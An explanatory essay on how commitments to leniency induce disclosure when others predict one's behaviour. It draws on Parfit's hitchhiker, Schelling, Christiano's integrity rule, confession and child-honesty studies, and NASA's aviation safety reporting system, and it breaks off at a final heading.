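# How promising not to punish can induce disclosure when others predict what you will do

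## How being predicted changes what it pays to do

People, firms and states often decide what to do by predicting how someone else will respond. A bank lends to customers it expects to repay. A government thinking of moving troops over a border first asks what the neighbouring state would do, and an employee who has made a serious mistake considers how his manager would react before he admits it. Decision theory studies how a single agent should choose, and game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Both fields have long dealt with the agent whose response others try to predict. That agent can gain from a policy even though each act under it looks like a loss when the time comes.

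A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe, such as "if the bank lends me money, I repay it." A disposition is what the agent would do in a given situation, whether or not the situation ever arises. A predictor is anyone who acts on an expectation of what the agent would do, such as a bank clerk who uses a credit form to decide whether to lend.

A borrower can ask whether repaying makes sense either before he takes the loan or when it falls due. When it falls due, he already has the money, so repaying only makes him poorer, leaving aside his conscience and the courts. Before the loan, he must also consider that a bank will lend him nothing if it can tell he would not repay. So he may have good reason to want a policy of repaying, but no reason of that kind to repay once the debt is due.

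### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example of this conflict comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he stops the only other driver there. He cannot pay her now but promises a large reward if she takes him home. He never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He is also what Parfit calls transparent, meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. He knows he would gain nothing by paying once he was home, so the driver can tell that his promise is a lie, and she leaves him in the desert for the night.

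Later writers raised the stakes. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's retelling on LessWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* page, the traveller is dying of thirst, and the driver, who is purely selfish and very good at reading faces, wants $100 from a cash machine in town. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set the fee at $1,000, treated the traveller's death as equivalent to his losing $1,000,000, and assumed that the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy.

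With those sums, suppose for now that the driver never errs and that the detour costs her a little, so she will make it only for the money. Backward induction solves such a game from the last move to the first, assuming that each player does what is best for them at that point. The traveller moves last, once he is in town. Paying would leave him $1,000 poorer and walking off would lose him nothing, so he walks off. The driver, who moves before him, predicts this and drives on, because she would rather make no detour than make one for nothing. The traveller loses $1,000,000. Both would have been better off with the ride and the payment, he by $999,000 and she by the fee less the cost of the detour.

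The traveller's promise to pay is not credible, meaning that the driver has no good reason to expect him to keep it. Parfit argued that the traveller cannot solve this by deciding to pay, even though deciding would save him. The traveller knows that he never does what will be worse for him, and that paying will be worse for him once he is home. He therefore knows that he will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

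Economists call the traveller's predicament time inconsistency, because he prefers one action beforehand and another later. In the desert he wants it to be true that he will pay, but in town he would rather keep the money, even though he has learned nothing unexpected in between. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) analysed the same problem in government policy, and the economics Nobel Prize committee (2004) named it as the paper's key insight. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of flood relief. A government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain has reason to announce that it will pay no relief, but once a flood has forced families out of their homes, it prefers to pay. People who foresee this build on the plain anyway.

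### How losing an option can help

Suppose the traveller could sign a contract in the desert under which he forfeits $2,000 to a third party if he doesn't pay the driver. In town, he would lose $1,000 by paying the driver but $2,000 by refusing, so he pays. The driver foresees this and takes him. The traveller has made a precommitment, meaning that he has fixed his later action in advance so that it no longer depends on what he would otherwise prefer at the time. The contract that binds him is called a commitment device.

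The contract only removed the traveller's option of leaving without paying. An extra option does no harm to someone whose outcome doesn't depend on other people, since he can ignore it, but the traveller's option harms him because the driver expects him to use it.

The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on this point. In one example from *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), a buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. Because the bet changes what the buyer will actually do, he only needs to show it to the seller and doesn't have to bluff.

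The same reasoning explains why a corporation would want the right to be sued, which textbooks list among its legal rights. Schelling's explanation was that nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if they couldn't sue it. The right looks like a liability once someone sues, but without it the company would not have gotten the loan or contract in the first place.

Commitment devices are often hard to find, and the other side can sometimes undo them. The seller of the house can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell the house for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. A commitment that the other side cannot see restricts the person who makes it without influencing the other side. Sometimes no device exists. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would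 gladly promise not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding.

### Empty promises and empty threats

Game theorists have a formal test for credibility that starts from Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Some Nash equilibria include plans that nobody would carry out. Suppose a union threatens a ruinous strike unless the firm raises wages by a few cents, and the firm gives in. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium because the firm would do worse by refusing and facing the strike, while the union loses nothing by making a threat it never has to carry out. But if the firm did refuse, the union would lose far more by striking than by letting the matter drop.

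A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would want to deviate at any point of the game, including points never reached. The strike threat fails this test because, once the firm has refused, the union would rather not strike. So unless the union can bind itself, in equilibrium the firm refuses and the union does not strike. Backward induction finds these equilibria in games like this one, where the players move in turn and see each other's moves.

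The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced the requirement. Mäler explained in his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which Selten shared, that it excludes threats and promises a player would have no interest in carrying out, and so yields sharper predictions. The requirement belongs to non-cooperative game theory, which deals with parties who cannot make binding agreements. Others can expect such a player to follow a plan only if he will want to when the time comes. If a player can bind himself, the theorist includes signing the contract as a separate move in the game, and the solution changes.

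Unlike the strike threat, the hitchhiker's promise fails even the weaker Nash test, because the hitchhiker does better by not paying if the driver is going to take him anyway. The hitchhiker must pay whenever his promise works, whereas a threat that works is never carried out, as Schelling pointed out, so the person making it bears the loss from carrying it out only when it fails.

### What the traveller should do once he is in town

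Subgame perfection describes what the driver should expect from a traveller who does what is best for him at each moment. Philosophers disagree about whether such a traveller is rational, and subgame perfection does not settle the question.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, given what one now knows. Nothing the traveller does in town can put him back in the desert, so CDT implies that he should keep his $1,000.

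Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, given what one already knows. The traveller already knows that he is safe, so learning that he had paid would tell him only that he had lost $1,000. EDT therefore also implies that he should keep the money.

Both theories nonetheless favour signing the contract while he is still in the desert. Parfit disagreed with people who see a contradiction here. In his example, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and he begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit called this "rational irrationality". By the same argument, a purely self-interested traveller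 has every reason to become someone who keeps promises, even though paying is still against his self-interest.

Yudkowsky and Soares drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had precommitted, which avoids the cost of contracts and the need to foresee each problem. They also thought it odd that a correct theory of choice should advise people to stop following it. They acknowledged that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this result and hold that rational choice can be inconsistent over time. The traveller should keep his money if we evaluate only the act and hold fixed everything already settled, but he should pay if we evaluate his whole way of deciding, including what others do because they foresee it. Updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to carry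 out the policy that looked best before the observation, also favours paying.

The driver only wants to know whether the traveller will pay. It doesn't matter to her whether the theory of rationality that leads him to pay is right or mistaken.

### Predictors who are sometimes wrong

So far the driver has read the traveller perfectly, but she does not have to. Suppose that every traveller says he will pay, and that she judges correctly with probability *p*, whether he is honest or lying. A traveller she disbelieves loses his life. A traveller she believes loses the fee if he would pay and nothing if he would not. With the fee at $1,000 and his life at $1,000,000, the expected losses are as follows.

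| Driver's accuracy | Expected loss of a traveller who would pay | Expected loss of a traveller who would not |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $10,990 | $990,000 |
| 75% | $250,750 | $750,000 |
| 51% | $490,510 | $510,000 |
| 50% (pure guessing) | $500,500 | $500,000 |

If *V* is the value of the rescue and *c* the fee, the policy of paying does better whenever *p* is greater than *V*/(2*V* − *c*). With the sums above, that is about 50.03%, barely above chance. The Alignment Forum page on the problem likewise says that the driver need only be fairly good at reading faces, so long as the traveller values the change in his chances of survival at more than the fee. The threshold is this low because the rescue is worth far more than the fee. If the ride were worth only $2,000 to him, the driver would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

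A policy of paying helps the traveller get a ride only if the driver's prediction depends on something about him that would be different if he were not going to pay. Suppose she takes him because he comes from a town whose people usually pay. She may be right nearly every time she uses this rule, but he gets the ride whatever he intends to do, so a policy of paying does not help him get it.

Parfit also noted that self-interested people may do best of all by only appearing trustworthy, keeping most promises for the sake of appearances and breaking those that nobody will find out about. This works for good liars, but Parfit replied that many people lie badly, and that since everyone is transparent to some degree, the argument for being trustworthy may apply in real life.

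Nate Soares took this much further in *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, on his blog Minding Our Way. A "Newcomblike" problem is roughly one in which others act on knowledge of how you will decide. The name comes from a puzzle about a predictor who fills a box according to what she expects the chooser to take. Soares argued that most dealings between people are Newcomblike, because people form first impressions instantly, read expressions that others cannot fully control, and seldom hire or go into business with someone before getting to know them. When he worked at Google and needed several team leads to approve a project, he pitched it to each one differently, based on how he expected that person to decide.

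His example is a job interview. A candidate who comes in looking confident gets the job, worth $100,000, however he then behaves. One who comes in looking shy gets nothing if he is timid, and if he tries to be bold he is laughed at, which is worth minus $10. Once the interview starts, being timid is therefore never worse than being bold and sometimes $10 better. But a candidate who knows he will be bold comes in looking confident and gets the job, while one who knows he will follow this reasoning and be timid comes in looking shy and gets nothing.

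One could object that reputation and repeated dealings already explain why people keep their word. If the traveller crosses the desert often and drivers talk to one another, a bad name may cost him more than $1,000, and then paying is the better act under CDT, as under any other theory. Schelling relied on this when he wrote that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future ones. Soares accepted that people commonly trace the sense of honour to repeated dealings in small tribes. He also accepted that one can argue that CDT copes well enough when dealings repeat, though he disagreed somewhat. But he answered that the same habits also serve people in encounters that happen only once.

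That answer is plausible, but it leaves open how much prediction matters apart from reputation. The interview example assumes a link between demeanour and later conduct without measuring it, and most of the everyday dealings Soares had in mind are between people who will meet again or have acquaintances in common. A clean test would be an act that nobody will ever hear about, owed to someone who could tell beforehand whether the other person would do it. Such cases exist, but they are probably much rarer than "the norm" suggests. In the common cases, reputation and being easy to read both give people reason to act the same way.

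Two policies of this sort are common in dealings between people, firms and states. One is to spare someone whom one would like to punish, because he would not have come forward had he expected punishment. Like the traveller's promise, this policy requires whoever follows it to act against his own wishes each time it works. The other is to punish someone whom one would rather let go, because the expectation of punishment deters others from doing harm. Whoever follows this policy has to carry out the unwanted punishment each time deterrence fails.

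## Confessions and secrets between two people

An employee has made a mistake that nobody else has noticed. If he tells his manager about it, she can still limit the damage. She would also like to punish him, because she is angry and because her own boss admires a firm hand. Suppose the possible outcomes have these values for the two of them:

| What happens | Manager gets | Employee gets |
|---|---|---|
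| He hides the mistake | 0 | −1 on average |
| He discloses it and she spares him | 10 | 0 |
| He discloses it and she punishes him | 12 | −5 |

Punishment lowers the employee's payoff by 5. One in five hidden mistakes is discovered anyway and brings the same punishment, so hiding a mistake lowers his payoff by 1 on average. The manager gets 0 from a hidden mistake even if she finds it later, because by then she can no longer limit the damage.

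The manager moves last. Once she has heard the confession, punishing him is worth 12 to her and sparing him only 10, so she punishes. The employee can predict this before he says anything. He would lose 5 by disclosing the mistake and only 1 by hiding it, so he hides it, and the manager ends with 0.

If the firm has a rule that forbids managers to punish any mistake an employee reports himself, the employee loses nothing by disclosing, so he does, and the manager ends with 10. The rule removes her best outcome, but she would not have reached it without the rule either. Like the traveller who pays after his ride, she has to give up 2 when she already has the information.

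### When it pays to own up

Most managers aren't bound by such a rule, so the employee has to guess what his manager will do. If he thinks she will punish disclosure with probability *q*, his expected loss is 5*q* from disclosing and 5 × 0.2 = 1 from hiding. He should disclose only if *q* is below 0.2, meaning he is more than 80% sure she won't punish him.

The size of the punishment doesn't affect whether an employee confesses a mistake, because it is the same whether he confesses or his manager catches him. He only compares how likely she is to punish a confession with how likely she is to find the mistake herself. If she found half of all hidden mistakes, he would need to be only 50% sure of mercy. If she never found any, even certain mercy would give him no selfish reason to confess.

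A manager can also punish every confession, but more lightly than the mistakes she uncovers herself, so long as the punishment lowers the employee's payoff by less than 1. Or she can punish only some confessions. If her staff knew that she punished one in ten, they would still disclose, and her payoff would average 10.2, slightly more than if she spared everyone. But they see few confessions and can't easily tell one in ten from one in three, so it is easier for them to believe a manager who has never punished a confession.

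These calculations start after the mistake has been made, and they don't account for the possibility that people who expect mercy will do more harm.

### Whether people confess by this rule

Sznycer, Schniter and colleagues (2015), in *Regulatory adaptations for delivering information*, studied people who had gained something at another person's expense without that person knowing. In their model, the offender confesses to the victim if

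*B* − *C* > *p*(*kB* − *C*)

Here *C* is the offender's loss from the victim's reaction, and *B* is whatever he gains by confessing, such as credit for honesty. The chance that the victim would find out without a confession is *p*, and *k* is the share of *B* that the offender would still get in that case. The employee's rule is a special case in which *C* is 5 and *B* is the punishment he can expect to avoid by confessing, which is 5(1 − *q*). The share *k* is 0 because she shows no mercy if she has to find the mistake herself. The condition then reduces to *q* < *p*.

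The model predicts that people will confess more readily when the victim is likely to find out anyway, when confessing brings more benefit, and when the offence did the victim little harm. Less obviously, it also predicts that they will confess more readily when they gained a lot from the offence. The reasoning is that victims are angry at how little weight the offender gave to their interests, and someone who does harm for a trivial gain must have given those interests very little weight.

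The researchers first asked 89 students to recall a time when they had harmed someone who did not know about it or did not know who was responsible. Some described a harm they later confessed, and others described one they never confessed. On a seven-point scale, those who confessed rated the chance that the victim would have found out anyway at 3.34 on average, compared with 2.22 for those who kept quiet. One student who had done too little on a group assignment kept quiet because the others had no way of knowing what he was capable of. Those who confessed also rated the benefit of confessing higher, at 4.80 compared with 4.01. The harm to the victim and the gain to the offender did not differ between the groups. The ratings were based on memories, and those who confessed had since heard the victim's side, which may have changed their ratings.

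So Sznycer and colleagues ran two experiments with imaginary offences, one on 257 students and one on 913 people whom they recruited online. In one story, the participant scribbles on what looks like scrap paper and turns out to be a classmate's winning lottery ticket. Participants said how willing they would be to confess. They then learned one more fact, for instance that the ticket was worth $10 or $1,000, or that the classmate had or had not walked past while they were scribbling. Finally they said how far this changed their answer, from −3 to +3 in the student experiment and from −2 to +2 online. The average changes were:

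| What the new fact was about | Students, low | Students, high | Online, low | Online, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the victim finds out | −0.07 | +0.77 | −0.12 | +0.56 |
| Benefit of confessing | +0.27 | +1.11 | +0.32 | +0.83 |
| Cost to the victim | +0.94 | −0.20 | +0.62 | −0.01 |
| Offender's gain from the offence | −0.52 | +0.88 | −0.61 | +0.56 |

All four facts moved people in the predicted direction, and the chance of discovery did so in every story in both experiments. The cost and gain made no clear difference in a story about eating a colleague's sandwich, perhaps because too little was at stake.

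People only said what they would do, and none of the facts was a promise of forgiveness. So the experiments support the part of the employee's rule about the chance of discovery better than the part about mercy. They also suggest that a promise of mercy is most needed when the harm is serious or discovery is unlikely. Either made people less willing to confess, yet the victim often has the most to gain from knowing in these cases. A manager who checks everything will hear more confessions, but some will be about mistakes she would have found anyway.

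### Children and the threat of punishment

Talwar, Arruda and Yachison (2015), in *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior*, varied the punishment that 372 children aged four to eight expected. According to the Association for Psychological Science, each child first played a game of guessing toys from their sounds. The researcher then brought out a new toy with an unrelated sound, told the child not to peek, and left the room for a minute while a hidden camera ran. According to McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work* (2014), 251 of the children peeked, and 167 of those lied about it.

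Some children expected to be in trouble if they had peeked and others did not. Some also heard that the researcher would be happy if they told the truth, and others that telling the truth was the right thing to do. The Conversation gave approximate figures for how many lied:

| What the child heard | Punishment expected | No punishment expected |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal to tell the truth | over 80% | over 80% |
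| The truth will make the researcher happy | about 50% | about 50% |
| Telling the truth is the right thing to do | about 80% | about 40% |

Expecting punishment made no group more honest, and it cancelled the effect of telling children that honesty was right. According to McGill University, Talwar concluded that punishment does not promote truth-telling. But mercy alone may not be enough, because children who heard no appeal (top row) lied just as often when they expected no punishment as when they expected it.

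The employee's rule is one possible explanation. A child who believes nobody saw him peek has almost no fear of discovery, so removing the punishment gives him no reason to confess, and any lingering fear of trouble is a reason to stay quiet. But he can please the researcher by confessing, and that gain is *B* in the model of Sznycer and colleagues. This is a guess about what the children were thinking, but it fits the figures. If it is right, a manager who rarely finds hidden mistakes should thank people for reporting them, as well as not punishing them.

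The timing of her promise may also matter. According to Education Week (2014), the researchers suggested that appeals may work only before a child has said anything, because children who have lied once tend to stick to the lie. An employee who has already told his manager that everything is fine would have to admit the lie as well as the mistake.

Peeking at a toy is a small offence, and most of the children came from white families with middle or high incomes. The psychologists Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee also compared two schools in West Africa, one where teachers slapped and spanked pupils and one where they used milder methods such as time-outs. Trum wrote in McGill's *Reporter* that the pupils who faced beatings lied often and well, while many at the other school did not lie at all. The schools may have differed in ways besides discipline, so the comparison is only suggestive.

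Punishing the lie rather than the misdeed doesn't seem to help either. In Brock University's *Brock research provides tips to reduce children's lying* (2024), the psychologist Angela Evans said earlier studies had found that it makes children lie more because they fear getting into trouble. She and Talwar found that encouraging honesty and praising it together made children less likely to lie to cover up what they had done.

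### How well the employee must read the manager

A manager who has decided to spare people benefits only if they can tell. Suppose the employee has probability *a* of correctly predicting whether she would punish him, and discloses only if he expects to be spared. If she would spare him, he discloses with probability *a*, so she gets 10*a* on average. If she would punish him, he discloses only when he predicts wrongly, so she gets 12(1 − *a*) on average.

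| Accuracy of the reading | Manager who would spare | Manager who would punish |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure guessing) | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 55% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.6 |

Sparing does better when 10*a* exceeds 12(1 − *a*), that is, when *a* is above 12/22, or about 0.55. The threshold rises as she gains more from punishing. If punishing a confessed mistake were worth 30 to her instead of 12, he would have to be right more than 75% of the time for sparing to do better.

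That calculation assumes that the employee acts on his impression even when it is weak, which a careful employee would not do. Suppose he starts out thinking the manager is as likely to punish as to spare him, and his readings are right 70% of the time. Out of 100 such managers, he would judge 35 of the 50 merciful ones to be merciful, along with 15 of the 50 harsh ones. So when a manager seems merciful to him, there is a 70% chance that she is. He needs to be more than 80% sure before he confesses, so he keeps quiet.

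With even odds beforehand, the chance that a favourable impression of the manager is right equals *a*, so he should trust one only if *a* exceeds 0.8. When *a* is between 0.55 and 0.8, she would gain from being merciful if he acted on his impression. But he doesn't, so she gets 0 whatever her disposition.

How accurate his readings must be depends heavily on what he believes beforehand. If he thinks three managers in four are merciful, 58% accuracy is enough for him to confess to one who seems merciful. If he thinks only one in four is, he needs more than 92%. In a firm where nine managers in ten spare people, he should confess even to one who seems harsh, unless his readings are right more than about 69% of the time. A harsh manager there can collect her 12 because most of the others are merciful, while a merciful one gains nothing from her own mercy.

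All of this treats the confession as a single event. Most managers will hear about other mistakes later, and wanting to hear about them may be reason enough not to punish. Punishing gains the manager 2 now, but she loses 10 if it deters one later disclosure that she would not have punished. So if punishing this confession has more than a one in five chance of deterring such a disclosure, she does better to spare the employee, regardless of what he predicted about her.

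### Christiano's rule

Hardly anyone estimates these probabilities before deciding what to do about a confession. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2016) offered a simpler way to decide. He wrote it for people who judge actions only by their consequences, who he thought otherwise risk becoming short-sighted or timid. He had published an earlier version of the idea in 2013 as *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism*.

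When Christiano weighs an action, he pretends that picking it would make everyone know he is the kind of person who picks it. He then picks the action whose consequences he likes best.

His example is a secret a friend has told him. Passing it on might do some good now. But if the friend had known he would pass it on, she would often not have told him at all. He counts that as a disadvantage of passing it on, and it is usually larger than the benefit.

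The manager can use the same rule. She pretends that if she punished the employee for confessing, he would have known beforehand that she punishes confessions. He would then have kept quiet, so punishing him is worth 0 to her instead of 12. Sparing him is still worth 10.

Christiano admitted that this is somewhat odd. The friend has already told him the secret, and nothing he does now can change that. He answered that he imagines how bad it would have been if she had not told him, and decides as if he did not yet know whether she would.

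### Why pretend?

The employee may base his expectation on how the manager treated him before, how other managers treat people, what colleagues say about her, what he thinks someone in her place would do, or the look on her face. Christiano listed sources like these and pointed out that their influence must in some sense add up to 100%. He then argued that nearly all of them give a reason to behave well. What the manager does now affects what the employee will expect next time, what others hear about her, and what people expect of managers like her. If he reads faces without bias, he is more likely to see that she would spare him if she really would. And if he predicts her decision by imitating her reasoning, what she decides bears on what he concludes. If these reasons together account for all of his expectation, she should make roughly the same decision as she would by pretending that her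 choice directly causes it.

The weak point is that a source can shape the employee's expectation without giving the manager a reason to meet it. Suppose he confesses because she was kind to him last year, and she retires tomorrow. Her past kindness may fully explain his confession, but punishing him won't discourage any future disclosures to her. Christiano acknowledged that some of his reasons count only for someone who uses updateless decision theory (UDT) instead of causal decision theory. For everyone else, the rule is a good approximation when they have future dealings to protect or when other people can read them well.

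He also considered acts that others are unlikely to discover. Suppose Bob might treat Alice badly, and she would notice either half the time or only one time in twenty. To deter him equally in both cases, she has to react ten times as strongly in the second. She also has only a tenth as much evidence about how Bob behaves when he is unlikely to be caught, so she learns nearly ten times as much from each piece. Bob's expected loss of trust is therefore about the same in both cases. On this argument, that expected loss does not shrink much until the chance of discovery is very close to zero.

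A reader who commented on the post doubted that people react this way, arguing that we seldom know how likely an offender thought he was to be caught and that our anger doesn't follow such a neat formula. The reader seems right about anger. The argument works if people simply take hidden wrongdoing more seriously than open wrongdoing, but they would have to take it ten times as seriously for the consequences to balance as the example requires.

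### Objections to the rule

The same reader complained that the reasons in the second half of the post were ordinary arguments from consequences and did not support the particular rule in the first half. Christiano replied that he had tried to show the right behaviour depends less on circumstances than people think, so a simple approximation can work well.

Another commenter thought that an ideal utilitarian would have no use for a concept of integrity, because he would do whatever has the best results, taking into account any loss of other people's trust. The commenter accepted that real people, who can neither calculate all this nor deceive perfectly, do well to adopt some rule of thumb about keeping their word, but saw no reason to think that Christiano's was the best one. Someone on the forum replied that an ideal utilitarian should want to stop being one as soon as possible, since he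 would die in the desert in the hitchhiker case. The commenter answered that if making everyone believe something other than utilitarianism has the best results, then utilitarianism itself recommends doing so. Parfit disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on the same question, whether a theory can be right and still advise people to stop following it.

The commenter also argued, more practically, that people trust those who follow the usual norms, whatever a cleverer definition of integrity might recommend. We tell our friends that we will stand by them whatever happens, and someone who instead listed the exceptions would seem strange and lose their trust. Christiano answered that the promise is honest if the speaker means what the listener will take it to mean. Another reader thought the rule already covered the case, because people expect decent behaviour from anyone who has not warned them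 otherwise.

His version of integrity allows some lies. If somebody asks about a secret and refusing to answer would give it away, *Integrity for consequentialists* says he will probably lie. One reader suggested also refusing to answer some harmless questions, so that a refusal gives nothing away. A manager who has promised to keep a confession private could do the same.

People may also be wary of someone who is honest only because it pays. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, an August 2022 post, pointed out that such a person might later find an argument for an exception. The employee has the same reason to worry about a manager who spares him only because she calculates that it is in her interest, since she may recalculate once she has heard what he did. The post suggested that people who care about consequences might do better to value integrity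 for its own sake.

In *Taking integrity literally*, the writer Benjamin Hoffman raised a deeper problem with the rule of considering what would happen if everyone knew what kind of person you are. Sometimes the people around you want you to do something terrible. His example was a family hiding Anne Frank in the attic while the Nazis are at the door. If the family imagines that everyone knows what they are doing, their neighbours' disapproval appears to become a reason, under the rule, to give her up.

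Hoffman put this to Christiano, who replied that they need only imagine the neighbours knowing that they would act subversively if they were dissidents, without imagining telling the neighbours that they are. Hoffman did not think that was safe either, because the Nazis, like many groups that demand conformity, also distrusted people who agreed with them but might think for themselves. He argued that a rule that gives weight to everyone's expectations yields as soon as a violent enough gang makes demands.

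The manager could face a mild form of this problem. "Everyone" includes the boss who admires strictness. If he would hold her leniency against her, she must count that too under the rule, and it might lead her to punish. She could reasonably answer that she only wants the employee to be able to predict her. But that changes the rule, and she then needs a way to decide whose expectations count.

Hoffman suspected the answer is to separate the parts of a relationship where people want to share information from the parts where they want to conceal it. He doubted that anyone could calculate this afresh each time, and he thought principles exist so that people do not have to. He also wanted integrity that does not depend on who is watching. If everyone in his circle abandoned a friend, he wanted the friend to know that he would not.

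Christiano later changed his mind about part of the rule. In 2016 he was reluctant to take revenge, but if people wronged him because they expected no bad consequences, he was willing to do "malicious things" to them that brought him no direct benefit. He set limits on this even then, and did not think that being arbitrarily vindictive would guarantee that others never attacked. About six years later, in a comment on *Integrity for consequentialists*, he wrote that he still broadly endorsed the post but was now mostly unwilling to retaliate in this way unless the other person had opted in beforehand, for instance by signing a contract or putting down a deposit.

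## Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountaintop. All 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. Their company told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

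The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes and enforces the rules of American aviation, wanted to hear about near misses like that one. As Reynard explained in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, accidents are rare, pilots often die in them, and survivors may be afraid to admit a mistake because of the legal and financial consequences. Near misses are much more common, and the people involved survive and can explain what happened.

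But a pilot who describes a near miss may be admitting that he broke a rule, and the FAA can fine him or suspend his licence for that. He faces the same choice as the employee deciding whether to confess to his manager.

### Why the FAA's own promise failed

From 1968 to the end of 1971, the FAA gave immunity to pilots who reported near collisions. Eisenbraun (1980) wrote in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that participants came to believe the FAA had manipulated or left out the data they supplied. In May 1975, the FAA offered immunity again, for a wider range of incidents. Most aviation organisations opposed the programme, and according to General Aviation News (2012), nobody sent in a report.

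The offer did not cover reckless flying or gross negligence. A pilot therefore had to give the FAA his name and his story, then trust it to decide that he had made an honest mistake. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quoted Linda Connell, a later director of the reporting system, as saying that the airline pilots' union then told the FAA that if it wanted a system, the agency could not receive the information itself.

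So the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its researchers were already studying human error in aviation and wanted the data. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened under NASA's management in April 1976.

### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot misreads his altimeter and flies too close to another plane. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), he can send NASA a form describing what happened. The form's identification strip has his name and contact details.

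According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. If it describes an accident or a crime, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the pilot's name still attached. Otherwise, an analyst may phone the pilot to clarify details. NASA then date-stamps the strip with his name on it and sends it back to him without keeping a copy. The analysts delete anything else that could identify him or the other people involved, and NASA destroys the original report. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA can alert the FAA or the airport without saying who reported it.

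A federal regulation also forbids the FAA to use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish the pilot. If the FAA learns about the incident in some other way, for instance from an air traffic controller, it can still investigate and formally find that he broke a rule. But it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he uses the stamped strip to prove that he sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he learned of it or should have. He must also have broken the rule inadvertently, and the FAA must not have found him in violation during the previous five years.

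The ban on using reports and the waiver of penalties affect the pilot's choice differently. Suppose, as in the employee's case, that punishment would lower his payoff by 5 and that the FAA has a one in five chance of discovering the mistake on its own.

| What the pilot does | Loss if the FAA does not find out on its own | Loss if it does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet | 0 | 5 | 1 |
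| Reports to an FAA that punishes him | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reports to NASA, with only the ban on use | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Reports to NASA, with the ban and the waiver | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only the ban, the pilot does no worse by reporting than by staying silent, but he has no selfish reason to report. If he thinks there is even a small chance that NASA will leak his name, he does slightly better to keep quiet. The waiver gives him something in return for that risk. It is slightly less valuable than the table shows, because a formal finding stays on his record and makes him ineligible for the waiver for the next five years.

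Reynard, who directed the system, thought such a system needed the ban but could conceivably start without the waiver. He also thought people report because they want flying to be safer, and that most would stop if they saw no results. NASA therefore sends everyone who reports a letter of thanks and a safety newsletter along with the strip.

### What the exclusions protect

Someone who reports an accident or a crime loses both his anonymity and the waiver. The accident exclusion protects the official investigation, because investigators need to know who was involved. The system probably loses little information as a result, since a crash is hard to hide. The exclusion for crimes such as smuggling and sabotage stops criminals from escaping punishment by filing a report. Reynard's own reason was that his staff could not put themselves above the law by withholding such information.

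A pilot who deliberately breaks a flying rule without committing a crime loses only the waiver. Suppose he flies low over a friend's house to show off. NASA will still remove his name from his report, and the FAA still cannot use the report against him. But if a neighbour complains, the FAA can punish him on the neighbour's evidence. If the waiver covered him, he could plan the stunt knowing that filing a report would save him from punishment. Excluding deliberate violations preserves the deterrent against them, whereas competition authorities give up part of their deterrent when they offer leniency to cartel members.

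The waiver also doesn't apply when an incident shows that a pilot lacks the skill or qualifications to fly, which protects passengers. The five-year condition stops people from relying on the waiver repeatedly.

The ten-day limit probably exists to stop pilots from waiting to see whether the FAA has noticed their mistakes. A pilot who could claim the waiver at any time would have no selfish reason to report until he was caught, and the FAA would hear about fewer of the mistakes it had missed.

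### Why the FAA cannot go back on its word

The FAA never learns which pilot made a confession, so it doesn't have to resist using it against him, whereas the manager needed a rule to hold her back. The FAA's commitment device is its arrangement with NASA, which withholds the name the FAA would need to break its promise. The hitchhiker could still break his promise, but his contract made that expensive.

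The pilot still has to trust NASA while it has his name. In the late 1970s, NASA aimed to remove identifying details within 72 hours of receiving a report. NASA can't fine him and needs further reports for its research, so it has little to gain from a leak and much to lose. Once it has returned the strip and destroyed the original, it has no record of his name to hand over, even if someone demands it. The FAA stated in 2021 that confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management.

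Anonymity limits how far analysts can check a report. Reynard's analysts could phone the person who sent it, but they were not allowed to check the story with anyone else. Once the sender gets the identification strip back, nobody can ask further questions.

No such device backs the waiver. When a pilot shows the FAA his strip, the FAA knows who he is and what he did, and it can punish him. The waiver is an ordinary promise, which the FAA tried to withdraw after only three years.

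### Whether protection shields careless pilots

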